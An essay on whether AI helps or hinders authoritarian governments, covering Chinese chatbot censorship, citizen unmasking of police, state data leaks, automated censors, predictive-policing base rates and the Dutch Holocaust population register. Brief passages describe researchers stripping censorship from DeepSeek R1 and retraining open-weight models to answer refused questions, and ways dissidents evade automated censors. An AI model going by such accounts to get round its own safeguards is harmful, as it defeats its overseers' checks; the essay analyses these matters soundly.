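Buterin thinks people will have to work to make AI decentralizing. Cameron Berg, who runs a nonprofit that studies AI cognition, thinks language models undermine censorship by their nature. In *AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism*, a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, Berg (2026) argues that a model trained to predict human writing has to learn what coherent argument looks like, and so tends to test claims against evidence. China's censors used to control information by blocking websites and filtering search results. A chatbot holds millions of private conversations, each guided by the user's curiosity,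 and Berg thinks no firewall can control them.

Berg's evidence is that China has had trouble controlling what chatbots say. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent withdrew a chatbot, BabyQ, that said it did not love the Communist Party. In 2023 another, ChatYuan, lasted less than 72 hours after it called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression. Companies now have to show that their models refuse more than 95 percent of a set of politically sensitive prompts. Yet European scientists removed the censorship from a compressed version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which then discussed the forbidden topics. The free-speech writers Lukianoff and Thierer endorsed his argument, adding that better models encourage the habits of questioning that authoritarian governments dislike most.

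Berg is right that the censorship can be removed from a model people can download. His claim about private conversations is much weaker, because most people use a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, and the company can see what they type. This allows much more control than a censor ever had over a conversation between friends. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar of political communication in China, gives an example in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), an interview with her and the political scientist Margaret Roberts. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan a family visit to the Great Wall when the conversation turned to Mao Zedong. The application deleted the whole chat, including the ticket prices, without first suggesting a change of subject.

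Berg also argues that censorship must make a model worse at reasoning in general, so China will have to choose between good AI and obedient AI. He cites Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, which found that Chinese models refused political questions substantially more often than foreign ones. Some also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Berg stresses that the gap between Chinese and foreign models narrows as the questions become less political, which he takes as evidence that censorship harms the models. But if censorship damaged reasoning generally, the gap should remain on other questions too. A gap mostly confined to politics suggests that China can have a censored model that is still good at chemistry and code, and Pan herself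 says that these models perform very well in many domains.

Governments can also influence models they do not control. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how state-controlled media affects models. Models learn from text on the web, and a government that publishes many articles online supplies some of that text. So the "sum of human written knowledge" that Berg relies on already includes a great deal of propaganda.

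Even if a model answers honestly, people have to ask it questions. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper on AI and political information, predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news however widely they use AI. A Chinese student with an uncensored model can learn about the Tiananmen massacre in a minute, but she may mostly want help with her homework. The people most likely to benefit are those who already have something they want to find out or do.

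### Work that used to need an organization

An association can hire a lawyer, a researcher and a translator, which few of its members could afford alone. This is one reason authoritarian governments close associations down. Roberts points out in the interview with Truex that China has largely crushed its civil society over the past 15 to 20 years, and asks whether AI could do some of civil society's work instead. One person with a few AI agents might search millions of government documents for signs of corruption, or for evidence for a lawsuit against a local government, without meeting anyone in person. She offers this as a possibility and gives no example of it happening.

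Freer countries provide modest precedents. In 2016 a group of Brazilian volunteers raised money online to build Rosie, a program that checked the expense claims of members of Brazil's lower house against public records for oddities. It found one deputy who had claimed for thirteen meals in a day. Rosie later posted suspicious claims on Twitter, with requests for the deputies to explain them. Checking the receipts by hand would have taken a sizeable audit office, and the volunteers did not need anyone's permission because the receipts were public.

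Legal help has a more mixed record. Also in 2016, Joshua Browder, then a student, said that his chatbot DoNotPay had helped people in London and New York overturn 160,000 parking fines. The program asked a few questions and filled in a standard appeal, which was enough because many people with good grounds never appeal. But when the company later advertised a "robot lawyer", the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Today's models are far more capable than either program, so these cases are better evidence of what people will attempt with such tools than of how well they can now do it.

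Mistakes also harm a citizen more than an agency. In one American asylum case, a translation program changed "I" to "we" in an Afghan woman's written statement. The statement then contradicted what she had said in her interviews, and the court denied her asylum. Translation software has improved a lot since that case, which came to light in 2020, but someone who can't read the language of the court still can't check the translation.

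The larger objection is that the state has more data, more money and the power to decide the case. If AI lets a hundred times as many people appeal against a fine, the agency can use AI to reject the appeals, or raise the fee. The state can also stop publishing records. Chinese courts, for instance, now put far fewer judgments online than in 2020, which leaves less for Roberts's imagined researcher to search. And even a perfect legal brief helps only if a judge is willing to rule against the government. AI makes preparing a case cheaper, so it helps most where officials already have to answer a well-prepared complaint. That is valuable to citizens of a constitutional state, but much less so to the people who most need protection from their rulers.

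### Identifying the police

Citizens have found it easier to copy the state's surveillance methods. During the 2020 protests against police violence in Portland, Oregon, police commanders allowed officers to cover the names on their uniforms. Christopher Howell, a protester who had taught himself to code, responded by building a face recognition system to identify them, using photographs from news reports and social media. The city was about to ban face recognition, and Howell asked the council whether the ban would apply to him. The mayor called his project "a little creepy", but a city lawyer confirmed that private individuals could still use the technology.

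In Belarus, riot police wore masks while they beat people protesting the 2020 presidential election. Andrew Maximov, a Belarusian technologist living in Los Angeles, published a video showing how software could match the visible part of an officer's face to photographs on social media. He told the New York Times that technology was nearing the point where "the little guys can do it to the big guys". That September, hackers also gave the names and details of about a thousand police officers to the opposition channel Nexta, which published them and promised to publish more if the arrests continued.

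Some police officers would rather their neighbours not know what they did at work. The threat of exposure therefore gives them a personal reason to refuse a brutal order, even without any help from a court. This puts pressure on the third step of central control, in which officials need agents to act for them. But exposure may backfire, because an officer who has already been named has less to lose by staying loyal and more to fear from a change of government.

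Exposure also doesn't remove officials from their posts, and President Alexander Lukashenko kept both his police and his office. In May 2021 his government forced a passenger jet flying from Athens to Vilnius to land in Minsk, and arrested a passenger, Roman Protasevich, who was a former editor of Nexta. Democracies have milder ways to push back. When the artist Paolo Cirio collected 4,000 faces of French police officers in 2020 and invited the public to name them, the interior minister threatened legal action and Cirio took the pictures down. The French government could identify protesters using far better photographs, since it issues the identity cards.

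Newer AI has made unmasking easier and less reliable. In 2025 Dominick Skinner, an activist based in the Netherlands, said that he and a group of volunteers had named at least 20 masked American immigration officers. They used AI to generate the hidden part of each face, then searched the web for a match. But the generated part is a guess, so the search can match it to the wrong person. After an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, AI-generated pictures of the officer without his mask spread online with the name of an uninvolved man. Police forces make similar errors, but people can sue them for it, which is usually not possible with an anonymous crowd.

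### When the state's records leak

A government that gathers its data in one place also creates something worth stealing. In the summer of 2022, an anonymous seller offered a Shanghai police database for ten bitcoins, then about $200,000. The seller said it held data on a billion people, including several billion case records. Reporters phoned people listed in a free sample, and several confirmed details they had told only to the police. Getting in took no great skill, because someone had left a control panel for the database open on the internet without a password for more than a year.

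This leak did the most harm to the people in the files, who learned that any fraudster could now read about the crimes they had reported. Other leaks have exposed officials. Earlier in 2022, journalists published the Xinjiang Police Files, which a hacker had taken from police computers in two of the region's counties. The files included photographs of more than 2,800 detained Uyghurs and internal orders to shoot anyone who tried to escape from the camps, which the government called vocational schools.

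The Cyber Partisans, a small group of anonymous technology workers in Belarus, made a strategy of stealing the state's records. In 2021 they broke into the interior ministry's systems and took the national passport database, lists of alleged police informers and recordings from the government's own phone taps. They also published mortality figures which suggested that far more people had died of Covid-19 than the government admitted. The passport database, meant to let the police look up any citizen, also covered police officers and spies. Former police officers who had joined the opposition helped the hackers understand what they had taken.

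Investigators have used Russian records in much the same way. Corrupt clerks and police officers had for years sold phone and travel data to anyone who would pay. After someone poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public and leaked data, worked with news organizations to find out who had been near him. Using phone and flight records, they identified a team from the FSB, Russia's security service, that had followed Navalny on more than 30 trips since 2017. Some of its members had training in chemical weapons. Navalny then phoned one of the men, pretending to be a senior official, and got him to discuss cleaning the poison off Navalny's underpants.

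None of these cases depended on modern AI. Humans found the open control panel, bought the phone records and did most of the reading. But AI makes it easier both to get such data and to analyze it. The cheap matching of scattered details that Lermen and colleagues demonstrated on Hacker News users would also work on intelligence officers, and Amodei's example of what Claude Mythos Preview could do to banks and infrastructure also applies to a police database. Governments can use the same models to find and fix their weaknesses first, but a police department that failed to set a password may not do so.

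Leaks therefore add a risk to the pooling of data that Harari thought would favour dictatorships. The more records a government joins together, the more it loses in a single theft, and the more clerks have something to sell. A cautious ruler might keep the databases separate and limit who can search them, which would protect the secrets but give up some of the advantage of pooling them.

A leak does not always change anything. Leaked evidence is most dangerous to an official whose superiors, voters or judges are willing to act on it. Russia never prosecuted the FSB team that Navalny exposed. He flew home in January 2021, the police arrested him at the airport, and he died in an Arctic prison in 2024. Foreign governments could use the findings to justify sanctions, and Russians could watch his phone call on YouTube, but the FSB team worked for the people who would have had to arrest them.

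### The same hopes for social media

People have expected new technology to weaken rulers many times before. Orwell noted in 1945 that radio, once expected to bring nations together, had become a means of isolating them. Pan makes a similar point about social media in the interview with Truex. During the Arab Spring of 2011, people called it liberation technology because anyone could publish and protesters could find each other. Pan thinks it helped people coordinate but did not lead to democratization. Its deeper effect was to lower the cost of producing information so far that audiences fragmented. AI could bring that cost close to zero, but people will have no more attention than before, so being able to publish more may not help the opposition much.

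Roberts, who wrote a book on Chinese censorship, concludes that social media helped both sides at different times, depending on who was using it better. She expects a cat-and-mouse game with AI as well, in which dissidents learn what the government's systems detect and change their behaviour, and the government then has to watch them more closely. Neither scholar thinks a new technology favours citizens or rulers from the outset.

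The comparison may still be too favorable to AI, because social media let millions of people produce information, while chatbots could again leave a few providers supplying the answers. Roberts compares chatbots to television before cable, when everyone watched the same few channels and governments could easily co-opt them. China can block ChatGPT and supervise the models that remain, and most people will use whatever is easiest to reach. Pan adds that if people rely on a few models both to write and to learn about the world, whoever controls those models will have a great deal of influence.

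In another respect the comparison is too harsh. Facebook could remove a protester's page or hand over her messages, but someone who downloads an open-weight model to her own computer can use it without depending on anyone else, and can retrain it to answer questions its makers trained it to refuse. Pan welcomes Chinese companies' release of open-weight models, and says it would be hard to imagine people using AI autonomously if the companies kept their models closed and complied with the government. Even with private models, citizens who want to act together still have to reach each other, usually over networks that the government can monitor or switch off, and trust that others will turn up.

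## The view that AI leaves rulers misinformed

People who fear their government tend to hide what they dislike about it. Their silence makes them easier to rule from day to day, but it also leaves the government unsure how many of them are angry, and about what. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. If people are frightened, much of the data a government collects about them reflects their caution. This casts doubt on Harari's expectation that a government that pools everything it can learn about a billion people will end up with the best algorithms.

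Henry Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, writes that authoritarian rulers censor to stop opponents from rallying people around shared grievances. But rulers also want to know what those grievances are, because where many people are secretly furious, a minor protest can grow into a revolution, as in East Germany before the Berlin Wall fell and in Tunisia at the start of the Arab Spring. Censorship makes the grievances harder for rulers to discover, and it misleads the public too. When people feign support, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, they cannot tell how many of their neighbours are also pretending. They may find out very quickly once a few people protest.

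Rulers try to get around this problem. Farrell mentions petition systems and opinion polls that only officials may read. China also has a "public opinion monitoring" industry, which employs tens of thousands of people according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) reports that AI is now speeding up this industry's work. Talgatova's *Information Control in Autocracies* (2026) points out that leaders need credible information about what other members of the elite intend, as well as about the public. Those members presumably know better than anyone what the state can overhear, so AI may have even less honest information from them to analyze.

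### Errors that nobody dares to correct

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) applies the dilemma to AI. It argues in part that officials have a reason to falsify numbers that affect their careers, and that a model trained on false numbers will give false answers. Farrell and Shalizi's Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives an example from China, where the central government has judged provincial leaders partly by economic growth, and the provinces have found ways to inflate the figures. Local officials have also used force to stop people from taking complaints to the central authorities, who lost another way to check what local officials told them.

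The other part is that machine learning can reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose police send extra patrols to a neighbourhood because a model trained on arrest records rates it as dangerous. The patrols make more arrests there, the arrests go into the records, and the next version of the model rates the neighbourhood as even more dangerous. This can happen in any country, but in a democracy journalists, lawyers and researchers can point out the mistake in public, and officials sometimes have to fix it. In a dictatorship, correcting the mistake means telling the security services that they are wrong, which can be dangerous. Farrell, Newman and Wallace therefore expect these loops to be more common and more harmful under authoritarian rule. Their essay did not test its arguments, which Farrell has since described as "plausibility claims".

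In Maoist China, provinces reported much larger harvests than they had. The central authorities took grain on the basis of those reports, and more than 30 million people starved. Acemoglu's example of the Ukrainian famine showed that a well-informed government can starve people on purpose, but the Chinese famine shows that a badly misinformed one can still be strong enough to take their grain. Being misinformed made the state more dangerous to its subjects but no easier to resist. *Spirals of Delusion* likewise warns in its subtitle that AI "makes dictators more dangerous".

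AI might also help the central government get information without relying on local officials. A camera can record a riot even if the local party secretary wants to hide it from Beijing, and satellite images can show how much grain is in the fields. This advantage over paper reports is smaller where local officials control the equipment or its settings. In Henan in 2022, for example, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. The advantage is also smaller when the government wants to know people's opinions, which cameras can't record.

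The AI that rulers consult may also mislead them, because its training text already favours them. In Chinese, for instance, the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike has more than 27 million entries, while Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained word embeddings on each, which capture a word's associations as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The two sets of embeddings linked very different adjectives to democracy, freedom, collective action and events in Chinese history. Foreign models have a similar bias. Fortune (2026) describes an audit of models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, using 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. Countries with less press freedom tended to get more favourable descriptions in their own main language than in English.

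Farrell and Shalizi think governments will want such models partly to spread their doctrine. A maker of ball bearings could use a model to learn how to follow "dual circulation", a Chinese economic strategy, even if no senior official had written guidance for that industry. That would help the centre coordinate a huge bureaucracy. But a model trained to avoid awkward subjects and make everything fit the doctrine may also keep officials from noticing where the doctrine has failed. A government could fix this problem by keeping an uncensored model for its own analysts, if they were willing to pass on what they learned from it.

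### Yang's censorship experiment

The best evidence that repression weakens AI comes from *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang calls this effect the authoritarian data problem. When frightened people hide what they think, their data contain less useful information for training AI.

Yang tested the idea on censorship. Engineers usually build an automated censor by training a model on posts scored for political sensitivity. The model learns which features go with a high score. If people have stopped writing sensitive posts, or censors have already deleted them, the model has few sensitive examples to learn from, so successful censorship makes the next automated censor worse.

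As Farrell recounts, Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a political-sensitivity model from a real Chinese social media company, so the experiment was close to what actual censors do. The AI censored less accurately when there had been more repression beforehand. Its accuracy fell further in political crises, when a government most needs it. In the interview with Truex, Roberts explains that people censor themselves in quiet times, so the model's training data lacks the most sensitive things they might say. In a crisis they suddenly say them, and the model fails to recognize them. This explanation requires only that people write things in a crisis that they did not write before, whether or not those things are their true beliefs.

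Adding more posts from the same platform barely helped. A larger sample reduces random error, but it can't supply information that is missing throughout the sample. A pollster who interviews only people leaving the ruling party's headquarters will not learn much more about the country by interviewing ten times as many.

Data from abroad did help. When Yang added Twitter posts by Chinese speakers on similar subjects, the model's accuracy improved significantly, because the data now included the kind of language that people on Weibo avoided. Yang (2024) concludes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that open debate in democracies can help dictatorships censor.

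However, simulations have found that foreign data do not fully make up for the bias in domestic data, according to *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* by the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026). Law notes that people inside China write about politics in puns and coded phrases that are rare on Western platforms and would be hard for foreign workers to produce or label. He advises Chinese people who post on Western platforms to write as plainly as they can, so that censors cannot collect the latest codes from their posts.

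Yang's experiment measures how well AI recognizes forbidden speech, which is only part of what a ruler wants to know. A model trained on Twitter posts can learn to recognize a call for a strike, but not how many workers in Wuhan would join one. Training on these posts therefore improves censorship but leaves much of the dictator's dilemma in place, because the ruler still does not know what the silenced people would have said.

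### How automated censors work in practice

Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, examined an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sells. They tested whether disguising keywords disrupted it and whether it treated calls for collective action differently from other political threats. They also compared its decisions with those of human-led censorship and found a "notable gap". But they concluded that the system was better at profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which supports other kinds of control, than at imitating human censors. Such a system can help the police even if it often deletes the wrong posts.

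The choice of human comparison also matters. *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship*, a 2020 study of Weibo, describes a neural network that predicted which posts containing sensitive keywords would disappear significantly better than people with no training in censorship did. Experienced censors might do better than the network, but no company can have them read every post in a country with more than a billion internet users, so companies use people mainly for doubtful cases.

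Much automated censorship is also cruder than the systems in these studies. According to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, platforms generally use software that checks each post against a list of keywords. A homophone can therefore be enough to get past the censor. Large language models, however, are the best reason to doubt that Yang's result will last. They are trained on an enormous amount of text, including foreign text, before anyone uses them to censor, so an official can describe in ordinary words what to look for instead of collecting thousands of scored examples.

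China is already trying this. Global Voices describes a leaked dataset with 133,000 pieces of content and prompts telling AI models what to do with them. TechCrunch, which saw the leak, reported that the system looked for much more than traditional taboos such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Xiao Qiang, a researcher at Berkeley, told TechCrunch the dataset was "clear evidence" that the Chinese government or its affiliates want to use language models for repression. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025), an Australian think tank report that drew on procurement documents and job advertisements, also found the Communist Party using language models to automate censorship and suppress dissent in advance. These reports show that the new systems no longer depend only on what people dare to write on Weibo, though they don't show how accurate the systems are.

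Law argues that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read", and gives the example of the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in 2022. This claim seems too strong for current models, which can often work out a new pun from its context. They would have more trouble with a blank sheet on the first evening, but by the next morning an official could explain it in a sentence, and the model could apply the explanation to every new post. Novelty would probably still protect people for a few hours or days, which can matter a lot when a protest is spreading.

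People may also reveal in private messages what they hide in public posts. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a user of WeChat, China's main messaging app, who joked to a colleague about "immortality". The message vanished from the user's phone and the colleague never received it. The same thing happened when another user tried the phrase. Software was evidently checking private chats. People are less guarded there, so a censor trained on those chats would have better examples than Yang's public posts provided.

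But blocking the joke also warned people not to make another. To keep learning from private conversations, the censors would have had to let the message through. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that China has found a workable compromise, in which the central government still learns from the internet while censors keep people from using it to revolt. On that account, a clever ruler tolerates a lot of complaining and saves the harshest censorship for attempts to organize. The dilemma then becomes manageable, though people may still keep their most dangerous opinions to themselves.

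### The calibration dilemma

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that a government would face an "autocrat's calibration dilemma" even if it solved its data problem and had an excellent test for disloyalty. A predictive system estimates how likely each person is to be a threat, and someone has to decide how high the estimate must be before the police act. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, which creates grievances, overloads investigators with false leads and teaches everyone that obedience won't protect them. If it is high, real opponents go unnoticed, and the ruler wrongly concludes that the country is calm.

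Letting the machine act alone makes its mistakes more harmful, while having people check every alert creates a backlog. Anastasopoulos and Lian also expect governments to swing between the two errors, tightening control until there is a backlash and then abruptly loosening it. Their main example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy after the White Paper protests. The example is fairly weak, because that system tried to detect a virus rather than predict disloyalty, and the economic strain of the lockdowns was another reason to end them.

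Their argument about numbers is stronger. It depends on the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait a test looks for. If ten people in a million are real threats, a test that is 99 percent accurate for both the guilty and the innocent will catch about ten threats. But it will also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000, so only about one flagged person in a thousand will be a real threat.

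The same test works far better when the police already have suspects. If exactly one of twenty suspects is guilty, someone the test flags is guilty about 84 percent of the time. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for identifying known individuals, but they say that it cannot pick out unknown opponents from a whole population and that better AI will never change this.

### What happens with a second and third check

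The arithmetic alone does not support "never", because a more accurate test would produce fewer false alarms. But for half the people it flagged to be real threats, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000.

A government could also test people more than once. Suppose it gives everyone the first test flags a second test, gives everyone the second test flags a third, and acts only against those who fail all three. If each test is 99 percent accurate and their errors are independent, the numbers change quickly:

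| Tests failed | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flagged people who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

After three tests, the police have a list of about eleven people, nearly all of them real threats. Doctors use the same method when they follow a cheap screening test with a more careful one. AI could make the later tests cheap. Lermen and colleagues paid one to four dollars to identify a Hacker News user. If reading a person's file cost the same, a second look at all 10,000 people would cost at most about $40,000. Human investigators could not have read that many files for that amount.

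The claim holds only if a government could have three such tests with independent errors, meaning that an innocent person who fails the first test is no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the second. The tests would probably share many of their mistakes. A historian who studies the Tiananmen massacre may have the reading habits, search history and friends of a dissident, so every model could flag them. If just 100 of the 10,000 innocent people were like this, three tests would leave about 101 innocent people on the list instead of one. Real threats would then make up about 9 percent of the list, and adding more tests of the same kind would barely change that share. Better AI could help if it could identify why the historian reads this material, but a bigger model trained on the same police files might repeat the error.

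Opponents can also learn what the tests detect. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention coded language, leaving phones at home and meeting in person. Suppose real organizers learn to pass each test half the time. A single test would then catch five of the ten, but requiring a person to fail three tests would catch only about one. Extra tests protect innocent people but also give organizers more chances to escape, so the calibration dilemma returns. The government could try signals that are harder to fake, such as who spends time with whom, but people who expect this can change those habits too.

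The hardest requirement is a reliable record of who is a threat. Measuring a test's accuracy requires knowing the right answers. With cancer, a biopsy can show whether a scan was right. A police file shows whom the police arrested, but it doesn't show who would have led an uprising. If the police arrest someone who hasn't done anything, they may never learn that the arrest was a mistake, and it may go into the training data as a success. Local officials make the record worse when they hide incidents to look competent or report extra threats to look vigilant. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have reason to exaggerate how well the systems work.

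There may be no fixed set of ten people to find. In Farrell's account of how revolutions start, the danger comes from large numbers of people who are privately unhappy and join in once others do. Most of them have no plans that a test could detect a week earlier. A government could arrest every known organizer and still face a crowd of people who had never been organizers until that day. This is a better reason than the base rate to doubt that AI can predict opposition, because even a more accurate model cannot detect a decision that people have not yet made.

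### Rulers who can live with mistakes

Punishing innocent people often hurts a ruler, but less reliably than Anastasopoulos and Lian assume. PoliSciData summarizes a study of 28 million censored Chinese articles, most of which had nothing to do with politically threatening subjects. In a survey, people who learned that the government censored both political and non-political material supported censorship and the regime more than people who saw only political examples. Apparently the harmless examples made censorship seem normal. This finding may not carry over to arrests, because losing a relative to a prison camp is much more serious than losing an article. Still, it shows that false positives don't always cause a backlash, and a government that suffers less for them can lower its threshold for punishment and catch more of its real opponents.

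A ruler may even gain from an inaccurate system. People who believe AI monitors everything will censor themselves whether or not it does. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could be watching any inmate at any time. They think the bluff fails once people see the system make obvious mistakes. That seems right if a mask can fool a camera, but it is less clear if the system gets the wrong people arrested, since those mistakes give everyone another reason to be afraid.

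Rulers may also not need to know very much. A reader replying to Farrell's post pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949 without good data on public opinion. The reader credited its survival to a cohesive elite, close ties between the party and the army, and a weak civil society, and thought the party learned enough from informants and local officials' reports. This is a good objection to the view that bad data will bring a regime down. But East Germany's rulers also had four decades in power and the Stasi's vast network of informants, and they lost control within a few months in 1989.

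## Whether better records make persecution easier

A government that cannot tell what people secretly think may still know who they are and where they live. That was enough for much of the persecution of the twentieth century. In the Netherlands, the Nazis targeted everyone with Jewish ancestry, and a list of those people's names and addresses was much easier to produce than a prediction of which of them would rebel.

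*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson 2001) examines ten cases in which governments or occupiers used population data to persecute people, or in which statisticians tried to build systems that would probably have served that purpose. Six are from the Holocaust. William Seltzer, a statistician, and Margo Anderson, a historian of the American census, wanted their colleagues to face a history that statistics textbooks rarely mention.

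The danger of persecution may depend partly on how detailed the data are. National totals help with propaganda and general policy but are of little use to soldiers in the field. Soldiers can use a count for one village or city block to decide where to go, and names with addresses to find the people they want to take.

In one of their examples, American officials counted the people on the San Carlos reservation in Arizona in 1884 and gave them brass tags. The tag's shape stood for the tribe, a letter for the band and a number for the individual, and men had to wear their tags at all times. When an officer wanted some men who had poached deer, he lined up their band and picked them out by looking only at the tags. Records let a stranger find a particular person without help from the people who know them.

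### The Dutch register

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistical office, described a new population register that would follow everyone "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify local government and help social research. The register recorded each person's religion, and the Dutch finished it before Germany invaded in May 1940, so the occupiers did not have to build one.

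Jacob Lentz, who ran the registration office during the occupation, added an identity card. Identity papers had previously been optional for Dutch people, according to Jewish Cultural Quarter's *Identity Cards and Forgeries*. Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory* says that everyone aged 15 or over had to have a card from April 1941 and to carry it from January 1942. The card had a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number, and officials stamped a large "J" on the cards of Jews. Kenyon College's *Jacobus L. Lentz to Mayors and Commissioners of Municipalities* describes Lentz as a tireless perfectionist. Seltzer and Anderson think professional zeal and opportunism explain his conduct better than ideology does, and they say the same of several other statisticians who helped persecutors.

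This register recorded religion, but Nazi law defined Jews by their grandparents, so in January 1941 the German administration ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 160,820 people did so, of whom the Nazis classed 140,001 as Jews. As far as anyone knows, hardly anybody refused. The existing register probably contributed to this, since it already listed the religion of many people who might have refused.

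Lentz's office turned the forms into a card catalogue and gave a copy to the German agency that selected people for deportation. The work took months, even with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans controlled the Jewish population. The German security police did not want to wait, so they ordered towns to send in their own lists of Jewish residents.

Deportations to the death camps began in July 1942. From September, about half of the Jews the Germans ordered to report for transport did not turn up, although they knew the punishment could be a concentration camp where they would almost certainly die. The police, who had their addresses, then had to fetch them.

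About 73 percent of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. The historian Johan Blom, whose work Croes discusses, gave the most weight to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, above all its nearly complete population register and hard-to-forge identity cards. In Belgium and France, people had a tradition of evading the government, and the registers were worse.

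### The attack in Amsterdam

People in hiding needed false papers and food, and both depended on the state's records. *Dienaren van het gezag* (Meershoek, 1999), a history of the Amsterdam police during the occupation, describes two thefts by a resistance group in the autumn of 1942. The group's leader, Theo Dobbe, and a friend disguised themselves as inspectors from Lentz's office, carried out a sham inspection at the town hall of Huizum and left with a large number of blank identity cards. A few weeks later Dobbe and six others, dressed as military police, stole ration coupons from an office in Joure.

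TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam* says one forgery group had printed around 80,000 identity cards by the end of the war. But even a good forgery failed if an official checked it against the register. On the evening of 27 March 1943, nine members of the resistance, some in police uniform, overpowered the guards at the Amsterdam registry. They pulled the cards out of their cabinets, poured fuel on them and set off explosives.

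The raid destroyed only 15 percent of the data, according to Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*. Many cards were packed so tightly in their drawers that they did not burn. The raid also left the archive unusable for a long time, and sympathetic clerks could slip in false entries while they restored it. But the Germans had already been deporting Jews for eight months. Meershoek writes that the attackers knew how useful the register had been for the deportations, and made their plan when the Germans began rounding up students for forced labour in February 1943.

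The police caught most of the attackers within weeks, mainly because people talked. The Germans offered a reward of 10,000 guilders, two men who had heard about the plan let it slip at work, and a search of one attacker's home turned up an address book. The Germans shot twelve people that July. Some Amsterdam detectives had been much less helpful than the informers. One said after the war that when his boss sent him to check a suspected hideout, he sat down on a bench to think about what would happen to him later if he found someone. He then glanced at the houses and reported that nobody was there. A few months earlier, before the German defeat at Stalingrad, he had worked hard on the Joure case.

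The resistance also targeted Lentz's office in The Hague, which kept the receipts for all the identity cards, with photographs and signatures. Police could use them to check any card quickly. British aircraft destroyed the building in April 1944 at the resistance's request. According to the Anne Frank House, the attack killed 59 employees, some of whom had been secretly altering documents to protect people.

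### How much the register explains

Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes tested the usual explanations for the Dutch death rate by comparing towns within the country. They used a computer to match the lists of Jewish residents that towns had drawn up in 1941 and 1942 against a memorial book of the dead, and counted anyone without a match as a survivor. The matching covered 126,619 people in 306 municipalities. This method slightly overstates survival, at 29.6 percent instead of about 27, because a misspelled name or a wrong birth date could prevent a match for someone who had died.

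Survival rates varied widely between towns. About 12 percent of the Jews on the list survived in Winschoten, 25 percent in Amsterdam, 52 percent in Enschede and 64 percent in Tilburg. The Germans had registered Jews in the same way everywhere, so registration cannot account for these differences. Croes concludes that the nearly complete register cannot explain the low national survival rate either.

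A good register could have made all Dutch Jews easier to find, even if other things decided how many of them the police in each place caught. Local differences in those numbers therefore don't show that the register was unimportant. If records were equally good across the Netherlands, they cannot explain why one place differed from another, but they may still explain why a larger share of Jews was caught there than in a country with worse records.

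The study also sampled only people who were on a list, so it cannot show whether staying off the lists saved lives. Seltzer and Anderson believed that it did, because refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and they thought the refugees had more often avoided registering. This evidence is weak because Croes and Tammes found that even among people on the lists, Jews who were neither Dutch nor German survived more often than the rest. Something besides avoiding registration must have helped at least some of the foreigners.

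The town comparison does show how much survival depended on people. Among the 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jewish residents, fewer Jews survived where more of the local police were pro-German. More survived where there were more Catholics and where more Jews had converted to Christianity, perhaps because the converts had Christian friends who could hide other Jews too. Some plausible factors, such as a pro-German mayor or a high vote for the Dutch Nazi party in 1939, made no measurable difference.

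A register is also much less useful once someone leaves home. The police can look up where a person in hiding used to live, but to find her now they need searches, informers or luck. In Amsterdam, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis who hunted Jews for bounties caught about 8,370, some of them in hiding. Croes estimates that at least 28,000 Jews went into hiding in the Netherlands and that the police and their helpers found at least 12,000 of them. In Belgium, where a similar number hid, at most 8,240 were found. He therefore thinks the ferocity of the hunt is a likely reason for the high Dutch death rate.

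Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, dispute the figure of 12,000. They say it probably comes from a count of people the Germans sent to the transit camp as punishment, including Jews who had broken a curfew or failed to wear the yellow star. Their own estimate is about a third of those who hid or tried to escape abroad, or roughly 10,000.

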